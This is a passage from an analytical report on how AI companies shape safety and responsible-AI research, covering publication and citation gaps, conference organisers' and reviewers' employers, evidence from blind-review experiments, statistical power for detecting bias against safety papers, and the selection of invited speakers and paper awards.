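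Companies have a weaker record on responsible AI in the wider sense. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, compared about 680,000 papers by firms that hold AI patents with 5.3 million from 100 leading American universities, all published between 2010 and 2022. They identified the responsible AI papers with a trained classifier, keywords and a language model. Only 34.5 per cent of the firms that published AI research had taken part in responsible AI research. Companies had a strong presence at the main AI conferences but a much weaker one at those devoted to responsible AI. Moral questions, environmental concerns and ethical consequences also came up less often in their papers than in academic ones.

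The 34.5 per cent is less damning than it seems because it counts firms, not papers, so a small company with a single paper on image recognition lowers it as much as Google would. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a few leading firms publish about as much responsible AI research as elite universities. Their more worrying finding, based on 32 million patent citations, is that company patents seldom draw on responsible AI research.

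Academics also do most of the research on how companies handle these issues internally. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 such studies published up to August 2025. Academics helped write 87 per cent of them, and company researchers about 20 per cent.

Whether companies over- or under-produce safety research depends on what counts as safety. They do relatively more work on alignment and testing before release, and relatively less on bias and social harm. Silva's main argument is that this division matters in itself. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 mentioned race. Silva fears that if the narrower definition of safety becomes the usual one, conferences could publish more and more safety research while leaving these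 harms out.

But part of the contrast comes from Silva's definitions, which deliberately put most work on social bias in language models in the ethics category. Race would also have little relevance to the abstract of a paper on how a network stores facts, whoever wrote it.

### Citations

Company papers get far more citations than university papers. In the sample that Strauss and colleagues collected, the five companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations and the six universities' averaged 22. Google DeepMind had more citations than the four most cited universities combined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities.

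Topic doesn't explain why company papers are more likely than university papers to be among the most cited 1 per cent. In a regression that controlled for whether a paper was on safety and for its subject within safety, Strauss and colleagues found that the chance was up to about 9 per cent for company papers and at most 1 to 2 per cent for university papers.

Gnewuch and Ruas found a similar advantage for papers with company funding:

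| Funding, 2018–2022 | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

Their headline result is that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. These figures exaggerate the difference. The h5-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, and the percentages are that index divided by the number of papers. The index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so if a large group were split in two at random, each half would have an index of more than half the original. Small groups therefore score higher on this measure even when their papers are cited no more often, and the company-funded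 group is by far the smallest.

Medians are a fairer comparison, and the median company-funded paper still has about twice as many citations as the median paper with other funding. But funding predicts very little about how often any individual paper is cited. The correlation between funding type and citations was 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations, but the share of variation is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent.

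They also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular, because it cites other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than expected. By the same measure, publicly funded and unfunded papers each cite their own group even further above the expected rate, so insularity isn't specific to company-funded research.

It is hard to tell whether company involvement causes the extra citations. Companies can afford experiments that universities can't, and they release models and software that other researchers use and then cite. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a programming library from Meta. Companies also hire researchers who are already well known. A famous employer may well attract readers too, but none of these figures isolates that effect.

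### What never reaches the conferences

Companies can affect a conference's programme by deciding what their employees may submit. In the best-known case, Google managers tried to withdraw *Stochastic Parrots*, which FAccT went on to accept. In 2020 Google also introduced a separate review for research on sensitive topics.

A more recent concern is commercial secrecy. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite 2025 reporting by the journalists Heikkilä and Morris that DeepMind might be holding papers back for competitive reasons. They also give an explanation that doesn't involve secrecy. DeepMind used to be purely a research laboratory and now builds Google's Gemini models, and people who work on a product write fewer papers.

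Review meant to protect a company's reputation would hold back safety research that criticises its own products, such as evidence of bias, while review meant to protect it from competitors would hold back methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Delaney and colleagues mention competition as a reason not to publish, along with national security, the danger of helping attackers get round a defence, and the effort of writing a paper. They consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish. This may partly explain why there is so much of it, although it also suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models.

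University researchers may also need a company's approval to publish. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require it and come with tight limits on access. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes work by Joe Bak-Coleman and co-authors on the same difficulty, which is that much of the evidence people use to judge the technology industry comes from inside it.

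Companies' rules for approving publications might matter even if they stop few papers. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between people on the same side of the divide between safety and ethics, and that 5 per cent of papers provided over 85 per cent of the links between the two sides. A company that kept a few of the researchers who wrote those papers from publishing could noticeably widen the divide. Roytburg and Miller don't report who employs these researchers.

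Research also misses the conferences when a company releases it directly. OpenAlex, the database that Strauss and colleagues used, had no papers from Anthropic, so they collected them from Anthropic's website. Gnewuch and Ruas note that OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral also publish mostly through their own channels. Any study based only on conference papers or standard databases will therefore undercount company research, and probably safety research most of all, since it is one of Anthropic's main subjects.

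Tests for dangerous capabilities may be an example of safety research that companies publish outside conferences. Delaney and colleagues found nine company papers on them in 31 months, while Silva found only 11 from all authors at ten conferences in six years. The missing benchmark tracks could explain some of that difference, but companies also have little reason to wait months for peer review of a test on a model they are about to release.

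These companies don't seem to lose readers by skipping peer review. After the adjustment for shared authorship, Anthropic had 62 papers and research posts in the sample, averaging 131 citations, while Stanford had 828, averaging 24. Some of Anthropic's 62 weren't about safety, and some may have reached a conference later. Still, a company with a famous name and a model that people want to understand can get plenty of attention without publishing at a conference. Alignment researchers at a little-known university have much more to lose from a rejection.

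### Whether company authors raised the profile of safety research

Companies' share of all papers peaked between 2018 and 2021, when safety papers were still rare, and was already falling when safety research took off after 2023. This is fairly good evidence that companies didn't drive the growth of safety research simply by writing the papers themselves, since the two would then be expected to rise together. It isn't conclusive, because companies' share of safety papers could have risen while their share of all papers fell.

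The companies' preference for safety topics is also too small to explain it. They wrote about 30 per cent of the generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues compared, and 16 per cent of those papers were on safety. If they had written about safety only as often as the universities did, the overall share of safety papers would have been roughly 12 per cent instead of 13.

Companies more likely raised the profile of safety research through their products than through sponsorship or their own papers. Silva notes that work on simulated attacks, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chatbots. Any university group could try to make ChatGPT misbehave and write up the result without a company co-author or company funding. The chatbots influenced what researchers studied, and this would have happened even if OpenAI had never sponsored a conference or submitted a paper to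 one.

The case that companies help safety research is stronger for the attention it gets after publication. Their alignment and testing papers are among the most cited in the field, which must make those topics more prominent but may also draw attention away from others. A student who starts with the most cited safety papers will read mostly about alignment and very little about bias in hiring software, even if nobody has suppressed work on bias.

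Researchers could test much of this by combining existing datasets. Silva has promised to release the topic labels for all 69,290 papers, and the papers list their authors' employers. Together, these would show what share of safety papers at each conference has a company author, and whether that share has grown. Researchers could also compare citations more fairly by matching company and university papers on the same safety topic at the same conference in the same year. If the citation gap nearly disappeared, the companies' advantage would mostly come from their choice of topics and venues. If it remained, their resources and reputations would be more likely causes.

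## Peer review: reviewers' employers and the acceptance of company papers

Company employees write many of the papers at these conferences and also help choose which are accepted. About a third of the organisers of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2026 work for a company, as do about a sixth of the organisers of FAccT. A well-known employer seems to help a paper when reviewers can see the authors' names. When they can't, the measured advantage of a prestigious institution is small and may not extend to companies.

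### Who runs the review

The table sorts the 2026 organisers by employer, using the lists from NeurIPS, ICML and FAccT, and ICLR's *2026 Organizing Committee*. It leaves out the conferences' own staff and event contractors.

| Conference | Organisers | Company post only | Company and academic posts | Share with any company post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 87 | 20 | 9 | 33% |
| ICML | 31 | 7 | 3 | 32% |
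| ICLR | 20 | 4 | 3 | 35% |
| FAccT | 55 | 9 | – | 16% |

At the three larger conferences, a third of the organisers with a company post also have an academic one. FAccT gives a single employer for almost everyone, so its figure is probably too low. One person, for example, is listed under Carnegie Mellon University as an organiser and under Microsoft as a reviewer.

Many of the companies that employ NeurIPS organisers have little stake in debates about AI safety. They include the drugmaker GSK, the design software company Canva and Schneider Electric. Google, counting Google DeepMind, employs nine of the 87 organisers, more than any other company.

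Programme chairs have more power than most organisers because they settle the hard cases. One of ICML's four programme chairs in 2026 was at Microsoft Research and another was at Google. One of NeurIPS's five works at Google DeepMind, and one of FAccT's four works at Google. ICLR had one at the drug discovery company Genesis Therapeutics and another with posts at the University of Toronto and the AI company Hugging Face.

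The mix of employers among programme chairs can change quickly. In 2024, NeurIPS's *Organizing Committee* had company employees in four of the five programme chair posts, two of them from Meta. A year later, only one of the five chairs had a company post. If the chairs' employers strongly affected which topics were accepted, the mix of topics at NeurIPS should have shifted between those years relative to ICML and ICLR. Silva's topic labels would allow that comparison, though two years of one conference would be limited evidence.

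In the process NeurIPS (2026) describes, sponsors have no part in appointing the conference's organisers. The NeurIPS Board appoints a senior programme chair, who picks the other programme chairs in discussion with the Board. The general chairs fill the remaining posts. For 2026, they drew on hundreds of applications and on recommendations from people they trusted, chose an experienced person to lead each team, and had the Board review their choices.

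This procedure favours people who have done similar work before. Both general chairs of NeurIPS 2025 had been programme chairs in 2024, when they worked at GSK and Meta. Both general chairs of NeurIPS 2026 had been programme chairs in 2025. A company employee who does well in one role may therefore later choose other organisers, whether or not the company has bought a stand at the conference.

OpenAI shows how separate the two routes are. It wasn't on ICML's 2025 sponsor list, but Weijie Su, one of the conference's scientific integrity chairs in 2026, worked at OpenAI. Su is now one of five programme chairs for 2027, according to *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* by Huang, Mairal and colleagues.

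### FAccT's area chairs and reviewers

FAccT also publishes the names and employers of its area chairs and reviewers. Companies employ 24 of the 125 area chairs (19 per cent) and 76 of the roughly 640 reviewers (12 per cent).

| Employer | Area chairs | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 8 | 15 |
| Microsoft | 4 | 8 |
| IBM | 3 | 10 |
| Other companies | 9 | 43 |
| **All companies** | **24** | **76** |

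Anthropic has one reviewer on the list and OpenAI has none. Company employees make up a larger share of area chairs, who have more say over decisions, than of reviewers. This may simply reflect seniority, since companies hire many established researchers and few doctoral students.

An employer is also a poor guide to someone's views. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, whom Google fired in 2021, is an area chair alongside eight people from Google. The area chairs also include P. M. Krafft, who co-wrote the paper accusing companies of capturing FAccT, and Christo Wilson, whose company-funded audit that paper criticised.

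### What conflict rules miss

The NeurIPS conflict rule, which depends on shared institutions, keeps reviewers from promoting their colleagues' work but doesn't consider what a paper is about.

Suppose university researchers submit an audit showing that a Google chatbot gives worse medical advice to women. None of them has worked at Google, so a rule of this kind would let a Google employee review the paper. If FAccT had assigned papers at random in 2026, a paper with one area chair and three reviewers would have had about a 13 per cent chance of going to at least one Google employee. Organisers try to match papers to experts, so the chance is probably higher for a paper about Google's products.

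That employee might be the best-informed reviewer available and harder on Google than an outsider. Google employees co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, for example. But the employee might also know the people who built the chatbot, or worry about what a manager would think. A judge in the same position would normally have to step aside.

A rule about shared institutions also misses a reviewer whose students depend on a grant from the company under study. At WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, the software found conflicts by comparing email domains, so in practice it could easily miss a professor who also worked at a company but registered with a university address.

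Conferences could close the largest gap by asking authors to name any company whose products they evaluate and excluding that company's employees from the paper's review. This would be easy at FAccT, where excluding everyone at Google would still leave 117 area chairs and about 625 reviewers. It might be harder for a specialised topic at NeurIPS, where the people who best understand a model may work for its developer.

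NeurIPS reported that in 2025 it relied less on reviewers' bids for particular papers because some researchers had formed rings to approve one another's work. This also makes it harder for employees to seek out papers that criticize their company. In the same report, NeurIPS said it had recruited more area chairs through self-nomination, so a company that wanted more influence could encourage its staff to volunteer.

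### When reviewers can see the names

In the best experiment on how company names affect reviews, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the conference's programme committee into two groups of 121. Only one group could see who had written each paper and where they worked. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though a few received only three reviews.

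Tomkins and colleagues then estimated how much a famous name raised a paper's odds of a positive review from a reviewer who could see the name, compared with a paper of similar quality without one. They measured quality by the average score from the reviewers who couldn't see names. The last column shows how each result would change the chance of a positive review for a paper that would otherwise have a 25 per cent chance.

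| Authors | Papers | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a positive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 41% |
| At least one famous author | 81 | 1.63 | 35% |
| From a top-50 university | 135 | 1.58 | 34% |

The company multiplier is the largest, but its 95 per cent confidence interval (about 1.3 to 3.4) overlaps with the interval for top universities (1.1 to 2.3), so the experiment doesn't show that a company's name helps a paper more than a university's. The experiment also stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it doesn't show how many decisions would have changed.

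The multipliers are probably too high because two blind reviews measure a paper's quality only roughly. Blind reviewers of the same paper often disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.38 between their scores. If company papers were better on average, they would still tend to be better than other papers with the same blind scores. Reviewers who liked them for their quality would then appear to have been swayed by the company's name.

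This objection applies less to the bidding results, which use the bids of all 121 reviewers who couldn't see names as the comparison. Reviewers who could see names were still more likely to bid for company papers, but the multiplier was only 1.17. They also bid for a fifth fewer papers overall. Names seem to have affected which papers reviewers wanted to read, at least a little, before anyone had scored them.

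Two of the three researchers worked at Google, one of the companies that benefited, and they recommended that WSDM seriously consider hiding authors' names. They also describe an older experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank. Between 1987 and 1989, she randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to be reviewed with or without the authors' names. Authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see their names. That group would include company economists as well as people in government, so the result is only loosely relevant here.

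### When the conference hides them

ICLR switched to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun et al., 2021) compares 5,027 submissions from before and after the change. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell significantly. Papers that ICLR rejected before the change also later got more citations than those it rejected afterwards, which suggests that blind reviewers were better at recognising weak papers. But ICLR changed in other ways during those years, and a lower score affects the decision only if the paper is near the borderline.

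Other studies disagree about whether any bias remained. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) studied ICLR from 2017 to 2020 and found strong institutional bias in decisions, even after controlling for paper quality. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found weak evidence of the opposite.

Chen and colleagues looked only at the area chair's decision. They took 5,313 borderline submissions from 2017 to 2022 and matched papers from high-ranking institutions with papers from elsewhere that were similar in features such as reviewers' ratings and text. The odds of acceptance for papers from high-ranking institutions were 0.82 times those for the matched papers. That would lower a 50 per cent chance of acceptance to about 45 per cent. The confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 1.00, so there may be no effect.

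Both findings could be right. If reviewers gave papers from famous institutions slightly generous scores, an area chair who corrected for this would seem harsh toward those papers when they were compared with others that had the same scores. Both studies include 2017, when reviewers could still see authors' names.

The most thorough study so far is *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026). It examines 10,416 ICLR submissions with scores near the acceptance threshold, drawn from 31,711 submitted between 2019 and 2025. Among papers with equal scores, area chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often, by 0.5 percentage points in one part of the data and 1.6 in the other. Reviewers' scores showed no clear gap between the two groups.

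A stricter check weakens this result. Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the prestige labels at random many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. For 2019 to 2025, about 27 per cent of the shuffles did. They repeated the analysis on 5,486 borderline papers from ICLR 2026, where the gap was larger, at 2.8 points, and only about 3 per cent of the shuffles produced one that large.

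But ICLR 2026 was an odd choice for testing double-blind review because authors' names leaked. Some of the area chairs who took over after the leak may have known whose papers they were judging. ICLR reported that its decisions followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. That is reassuring about the overall process, but it can't rule out a difference of two or three points.

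Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether area chairs held papers from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard. If they had, accepted papers from those institutions should have turned out better than other accepted papers with the same scores. Instead, they got fewer citations, even after the study adjusted for how often other researchers already cited their authors. Across 27 tests of this kind, the study found no convincing sign of a higher standard. Area chairs may have treated a famous institution as a sign that a paper was good. That could be accurate on average, but double-blind review is meant to prevent it.

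### Preprints and papers that identify themselves

The gap in Ibrahim and colleagues' study came almost entirely from papers whose authors had already posted them as preprints. Among these, papers without a top-25 author were 3.4 percentage points less likely to be accepted at equal scores. Among papers with no preprint, the difference was 0.2 percentage points. ICLR allows preprints with the authors' names on them, so an area chair could have learned who wrote a paper by seeing it on social media, without trying to find out.

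This gap suggests that studies of double-blind review underestimate the effect names can have. *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text* (2020) makes the same point about its own estimates of bias at ICLR. The gap doesn't prove that names caused it, because researchers choose whether to post a preprint, and a confident team at a famous institution may post for different reasons from a team elsewhere. The area chair also may not have seen the preprint.

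Company papers may be especially hard to anonymise. Tomkins and colleagues cite work in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier papers. They also say that nobody could anonymise a paper about a large, well-known computer system. A safety paper that describes the training of a leading chatbot, or experiments on an unreleased model, is similarly hard to anonymise. Double-blind review therefore probably gives small university groups less protection from the reputations of OpenAI or Google than from each other's.

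### Whether the prestige findings apply to companies

The ICLR studies classify companies differently because they define prestige differently. Chen and colleagues ranked institutions by the number of ICLR papers they had published, which presumably puts Google near the top. Ibrahim and colleagues used CSRankings, which ranks university departments, so a paper written entirely at Google would seem to fall into their less prestigious group.

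This might help explain why the two studies point in opposite directions. If area chairs slightly favoured famous universities but not famous companies, Ibrahim and colleagues would find an advantage for prestige while Chen and colleagues could find none. Both effects are small enough that chance could also explain the disagreement. Neither study provides good evidence that company papers are accepted more easily under double-blind review. Someone could test the first explanation without much work by rerunning the 2026 analysis with a separate category for companies.

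Even if company papers did have an acceptance rate a few percentage points higher, it would hardly change how much safety research a conference publishes. Strauss and colleagues found that companies were only slightly more likely than universities to write about safety. Based on their figures, if a conference accepted 42 per cent of company papers and 39 per cent of university papers, safety's share of the programme would rise from 13.2 to 13.3 per cent.

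Who reviews a paper could affect its acceptance more than whose names are on it. *The present and future of peer review*, a survey of the evidence, reports that reviewers are more favourable to authors who share their gender, country of origin or scientific lineage. Reviewers from companies may likewise prefer the kinds of questions companies study, but none of the ICLR studies tests this.

### How much of acceptance is chance

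NeurIPS has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees to see how often they agreed. In 2014 it did this with a tenth of submissions, and the committees disagreed about 25.9 per cent of them. Cortes and Lawrence, the programme chairs that year, returned to the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They concluded that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had repeated the process, mainly because reviewers' judgements are subjective.

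NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, after submissions had grown to 9,122. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23 per cent of the papers, and that about half of the accepted list would again have changed. NeurIPS accepted roughly a quarter of submissions that year. Two committees each picking a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed about 38 per cent of them, so peer review was only moderately more consistent than random selection.

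Cortes and Lawrence also followed up 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. Chen and colleagues summarise the results as showing that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but much worse at telling which of the others were best. Reviewers have the most discretion, and so the most room for favouritism, when judging papers in the middle range of quality.

Because of this randomness, bad luck is usually enough to explain why a conference rejects a strong paper criticising a sponsor's product. But it would also make a modest bias against such papers very hard to detect.

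### How large a bias against safety papers would have to be

ICLR 2026 accepted 38.9 per cent of the papers that received a decision. If reviewers were biased against safety research, its acceptance rate should be lower. With $n$ safety papers, $m$ other papers and an overall acceptance rate of $p$, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about

$$2.8\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

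at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A similar formula works for reviewers' average scores. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, these had a standard deviation of 1.15 across all submissions.

| Safety papers | Detectable gap in acceptance rate | Detectable gap in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 0.32 |
| 300 | 8 points | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 points | 0.10 |
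| 3,000 | 2.8 points | 0.06 |

A study with 300 safety papers would probably miss a bias that lowered their acceptance rate from 39 per cent to 33 or 34. Review scores give a slightly more sensitive test. With them, the study could detect a gap of 0.19, about an eighth of the difference between the average scores of accepted papers (5.39) and rejected ones (3.96).

ICLR probably receives enough safety papers for a somewhat better test. Safety papers made up 6.4 per cent of accepted papers at Silva's ten conferences in 2025. If they made up the same share of ICLR papers with a decision in 2026, there were about 880 of them, enough to detect a gap of roughly 5 points. Combining several years would make smaller gaps detectable.

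Comparing company and university papers within safety research is much harder. If 100 out of 300 safety papers had a company author, the acceptance rates would have to differ by about 17 percentage points for the gap to be detectable. Detecting a gap of 2.8 points, like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found at the borderline, would require more than 10,000 safety papers. Silva found 2,182 accepted safety papers at ten conferences over six years.

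### A test with ICLR's open records

The ICLR studies sort submissions by who wrote them, but the same records could show whether safety papers do worse than others. The "primary area" listed for each submission in *ICLR 26* is a reasonable starting point, but a good study would also classify every title and abstract, as Silva did, before looking at the decisions. It would need separate categories for alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, fairness, and criticism of named products, because a bias for one category could cancel out a bias against another.

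The study could then compare safety papers with other papers on three measures: initial scores, before authors have replied; acceptance rates at equal scores, which would isolate the area chairs' decisions; and the share that authors withdraw. Withdrawals matter because authors withdrew about a quarter of ICLR 2026 submissions before a decision. It would be wise to leave out 2026, or at least report it separately, because of the leak and the reassigned area chairs.

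A lower score for safety papers wouldn't by itself show bias, because a fast-growing subject attracts newcomers, whose papers may be weaker. The study could check what happened to borderline papers after rejection, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, but it would have to compare citations within each topic because some topics get more of them. If rejected safety papers were later cited unusually often for safety research, the reviewers had probably been too hard on them.

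Only the conferences know who reviewed which paper, so only they can test whether reviewers protect their employers. For papers that criticize a company's products, they could compare the scores from that company's employees with the scores from the other reviewers of the same papers, and publish only the totals. Comparing scores within each paper would remove much of the noise from differences in quality.

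FAccT would be the obvious place to start because it publishes so much of this criticism, but it would have very few cases. If 50 of its 985 submissions in 2026 dealt with Google's products, only six or seven would have gone to a Google employee under random assignment. FAccT would have to combine many years of reviews or pool its records with those of the larger conferences.

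## Invited talks and paper awards

Invited talks have no published selection procedure comparable to the blind review that every submission goes through. When NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR announced their recent speakers, they described the speakers' careers, prizes and, in most cases, topics, but not who had proposed them, who else the organisers had considered, or who had declined an invitation. People outside the committee therefore wouldn't know if a sponsor had suggested a speaker.

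Paper awards are better documented than invited talks. The candidates have already passed peer review, and ICML and ICLR explain how they narrowed the list. A sponsor would have less opportunity to influence the awards, though very few people still make the final choices.

### Who spoke and where they work

The table covers three invited-speaker line-ups from 2025 and 2026, but not FAccT's. It draws on NeurIPS's *2025 Invited Speaker Lineup Announced* (2025), the talk summaries NeurIPS (2025) published later, and the announcements from ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026).

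Each talk is coded by the main subject of its description, using the earlier definitions of safety research and responsible AI. Talks mainly about harm to society count as responsible AI. Where the conference gave no description, as with all six talks at ICML and Max Welling's at ICLR, the coding is based on the speaker's research. "Unclear" in the sponsor column means that the company's sponsorship of that meeting is unconfirmed.

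| Meeting | Speaker | Employer | Company a sponsor? | Subject | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | Kyunghyun Cho | NYU, Genentech | unclear | Finding research problems | neither |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Yejin Choi | Stanford, Nvidia | unclear | Common sense and uneven abilities in AI | neither |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Melanie Mitchell | Santa Fe Institute | – | Testing how language models think | neither |
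| NeurIPS 2025 | Andrew Saxe | University College London | – | Mathematics of deep networks | neither |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Richard Sutton | University of Alberta, Keen Technologies | unclear | Agents that keep learning | neither |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Zeynep Tufekci | Princeton | – | Social damage from existing AI | responsible AI |
| ICML 2026 | Pascale Fung | HKUST, AMI Labs | unclear | Conversational and ethical AI | arguably responsible AI |
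| ICML 2026 | Susan Athey | Stanford | – | Economics of technology | neither |
| ICML 2026 | Sham Kakade | Harvard | – | Theory and large-scale training | neither |
| ICML 2026 | Aviv Regev | Genentech | unclear | Biology and drug discovery | neither |
| ICML 2026 | Verena Rieser | Google DeepMind | yes | Alignment of advanced models | safety |
| ICML 2026 | Arvind Narayanan | Princeton | – | Effects of AI on society | responsible AI |
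| ICLR 2026 | Maja Matarić | USC, Google DeepMind | yes | Robots that help people | neither |
| ICLR 2026 | Max Welling | University of Amsterdam, Microsoft | yes | Machine learning | neither |
| ICLR 2026 | Percy Liang | Stanford, Together AI | unclear | Developing models in the open | arguably responsible AI |
| ICLR 2026 | Katie Bouman | Caltech | – | Imaging black holes | neither |
| ICLR 2026 | Karen Adolph | NYU | – | How infants learn | neither |
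| ICLR 2026 | Pablo Arbeláez | Universidad de los Andes | – | AI for open science | neither |

Nine of the 18 invited speakers have a company post, and seven of those nine also have a university post. About a third of the organisers of these conferences in 2026 have a company post. The drug developer Genentech has as many speakers as Google DeepMind.

The one safety speaker, Rieser, works for Google, a Diamond sponsor, but this is weak evidence that sponsorship influenced the choice. Google employs about a tenth of the NeurIPS organisers, which is a rough guide to its share of the field's senior people. At that share, six speakers picked without regard to employer would include someone from Google nearly half the time. A committee that wanted a speaker on the alignment of advanced models would also have to seriously consider the few companies that build them.

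One of the 18 invited talks, or 6 per cent, went to a safety speaker, about the same as safety's share of accepted papers in Silva's count for 2025. Responsible AI in the wider sense, including Rieser's talk, accounts for three to five of the 18, compared with about 8 per cent of papers. If 18 papers were drawn at random, the chance that three or more would be on responsible AI is about one in six, and the chance of five or more is about 1 per cent. Whether the subject looks overrepresented therefore depends on how one classifies Fung and Liang, so these figures are weak evidence for any conclusion.

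Random drawing is also a poor model of how organisers choose speakers, because they seem to aim for breadth. With six places, a single talk on AI and society makes up 17 per cent of the line-up, so a subject has either no invited talks or a share of them far larger than its share of the papers.

In its October newsletter, NeurIPS described its 13 speakers for 2026 by theme. The themes include the ethical, social and environmental impact of AI. Talks in Paris will cover topics including explainability and climate, and those in Atlanta will cover topics including the effects of AI on communities and energy systems. NeurIPS doesn't list safety in the narrower sense as a theme, though a talk on explainability could easily touch on it.

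### Critics on the stage

Several of these speakers criticised the AI industry or its assumptions. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), planned to argue at NeurIPS 2025 that AI had become a huge industry and "to an extent it has lost its way". Tufekci warned in her summary that existing AI can already undermine the ways people prove accuracy, effort and sincerity. Choi, who has a post at Nvidia, which sells AI chips, suggested that making models ever larger may have limits. At ICLR, Liang complained that the public knows little about how the most advanced models are trained.

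Sponsors evidently either fail to keep criticism of the industry off the stage or don't try. But these criticisms differ in how much they would hurt a sponsor. Sutton, who works for an AI company himself, complains that companies are pursuing the wrong kind of AI. His remedy is agents that learn continually and plan, which isn't a safety proposal. Tufekci's concern is closer to responsible AI, but part of her argument is that people worry too much about superintelligence, so a safety researcher might not welcome it either.

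None of the published summaries criticises a particular company's product or conduct. This could be because organisers were avoiding offence to sponsors, or because the talks were general lectures to thousands of people from every part of the field. The summaries contain no evidence that favours one explanation over the other.

### The 2012 policy conference

One documented case of a technology company recommending a speaker involves a policy conference rather than a machine learning conference. The Intercept describes emails, first reported by Salon, between Google and James Cooper, a law professor at George Mason University, about the 2012 conference. A Google representative recommended that Cooper invite Catherine Tucker, an MIT marketing professor who had received more than $150,000 in grants from Google since 2009.

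The Intercept doesn't report whether Cooper invited Tucker because of the email or would have done so anyway, and Cooper didn't respond to its questions. But he worked at a university centre that had received at least $750,000 from Google. In other emails, he asked the company for help with the content of a symposium on competition and mergers, a subject on which Google had an obvious stake in what policymakers heard.

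Little of this applies to NeurIPS or ICML. Their organising committees are large and drawn from many institutions, and most of their invited talks have nothing to do with regulation. The NeurIPS budget shows that the conference could survive losing any one sponsor. A company could still email a programme chair, or one of its employees on the committee could informally suggest a colleague. The 2012 case makes this easier to imagine, and because the public knows about that case only through the released emails, it also shows how little evidence such a suggestion would leave. It isn't evidence that anyone has done this at a machine learning conference.

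The same article examined PrivacyCon, a 2016 US Federal Trade Commission event on privacy research, and found that 23 of the 41 speakers had financial ties to Google. Thirteen of the 19 papers had authors with such ties, but only two papers disclosed one. Several researchers replied that authors should name only the funders of the study they are presenting. One of them, Alessandro Acquisti, said it would be "nearly fraudulent" to list a funder that had not paid for the work.

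That rule is sensible for a paper, but an invited talk often draws on a whole career. The NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR announcements list speakers' employers and honours but usually not their grants, so the table above probably misses corporate ties among the nine speakers listed without a company post. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told The Intercept that a speaker could deal with the problem in a sentence at the start of a talk.

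However, knowing a speaker's financial ties is not enough to predict what they will say. Nick Feamster of Princeton had received over $1.5 million in research support from Google, and his talk at PrivacyCon covered security flaws in Google's Nest thermostat. The Intercept's reporting on these ties drew on a report from a group whose parent organisation took money from Oracle, a rival of Google. The Intercept disclosed this, along with its own funding from the founder of eBay.

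### How committees choose the best papers

At ICLR 2026, a single committee member could eliminate a paper from consideration for an outstanding paper award. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* that the programme chairs began with 36 candidates. Area chairs had flagged 20, and 17 had very high review scores, with one paper on both lists. Each of the 12 committee members then took three papers and could normally advance at most one, and seven members advanced none. The committee voted on the remaining five papers, but its chair and one other member did not vote because they had conflicts of interest. The programme chairs used the votes to recognise three papers.

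Each committee member was supposed to consult the paper's area chairs and one to three other researchers whose work was as close as possible to its subject. This should improve the decisions, but only that member and the committee chair could see the researchers' comments. For a paper that tests a company's chatbot, the closest expert might well work for that company. The conflict rules that Kamath and colleagues describe concern ties to a paper's authors, so they wouldn't necessarily exclude that expert.

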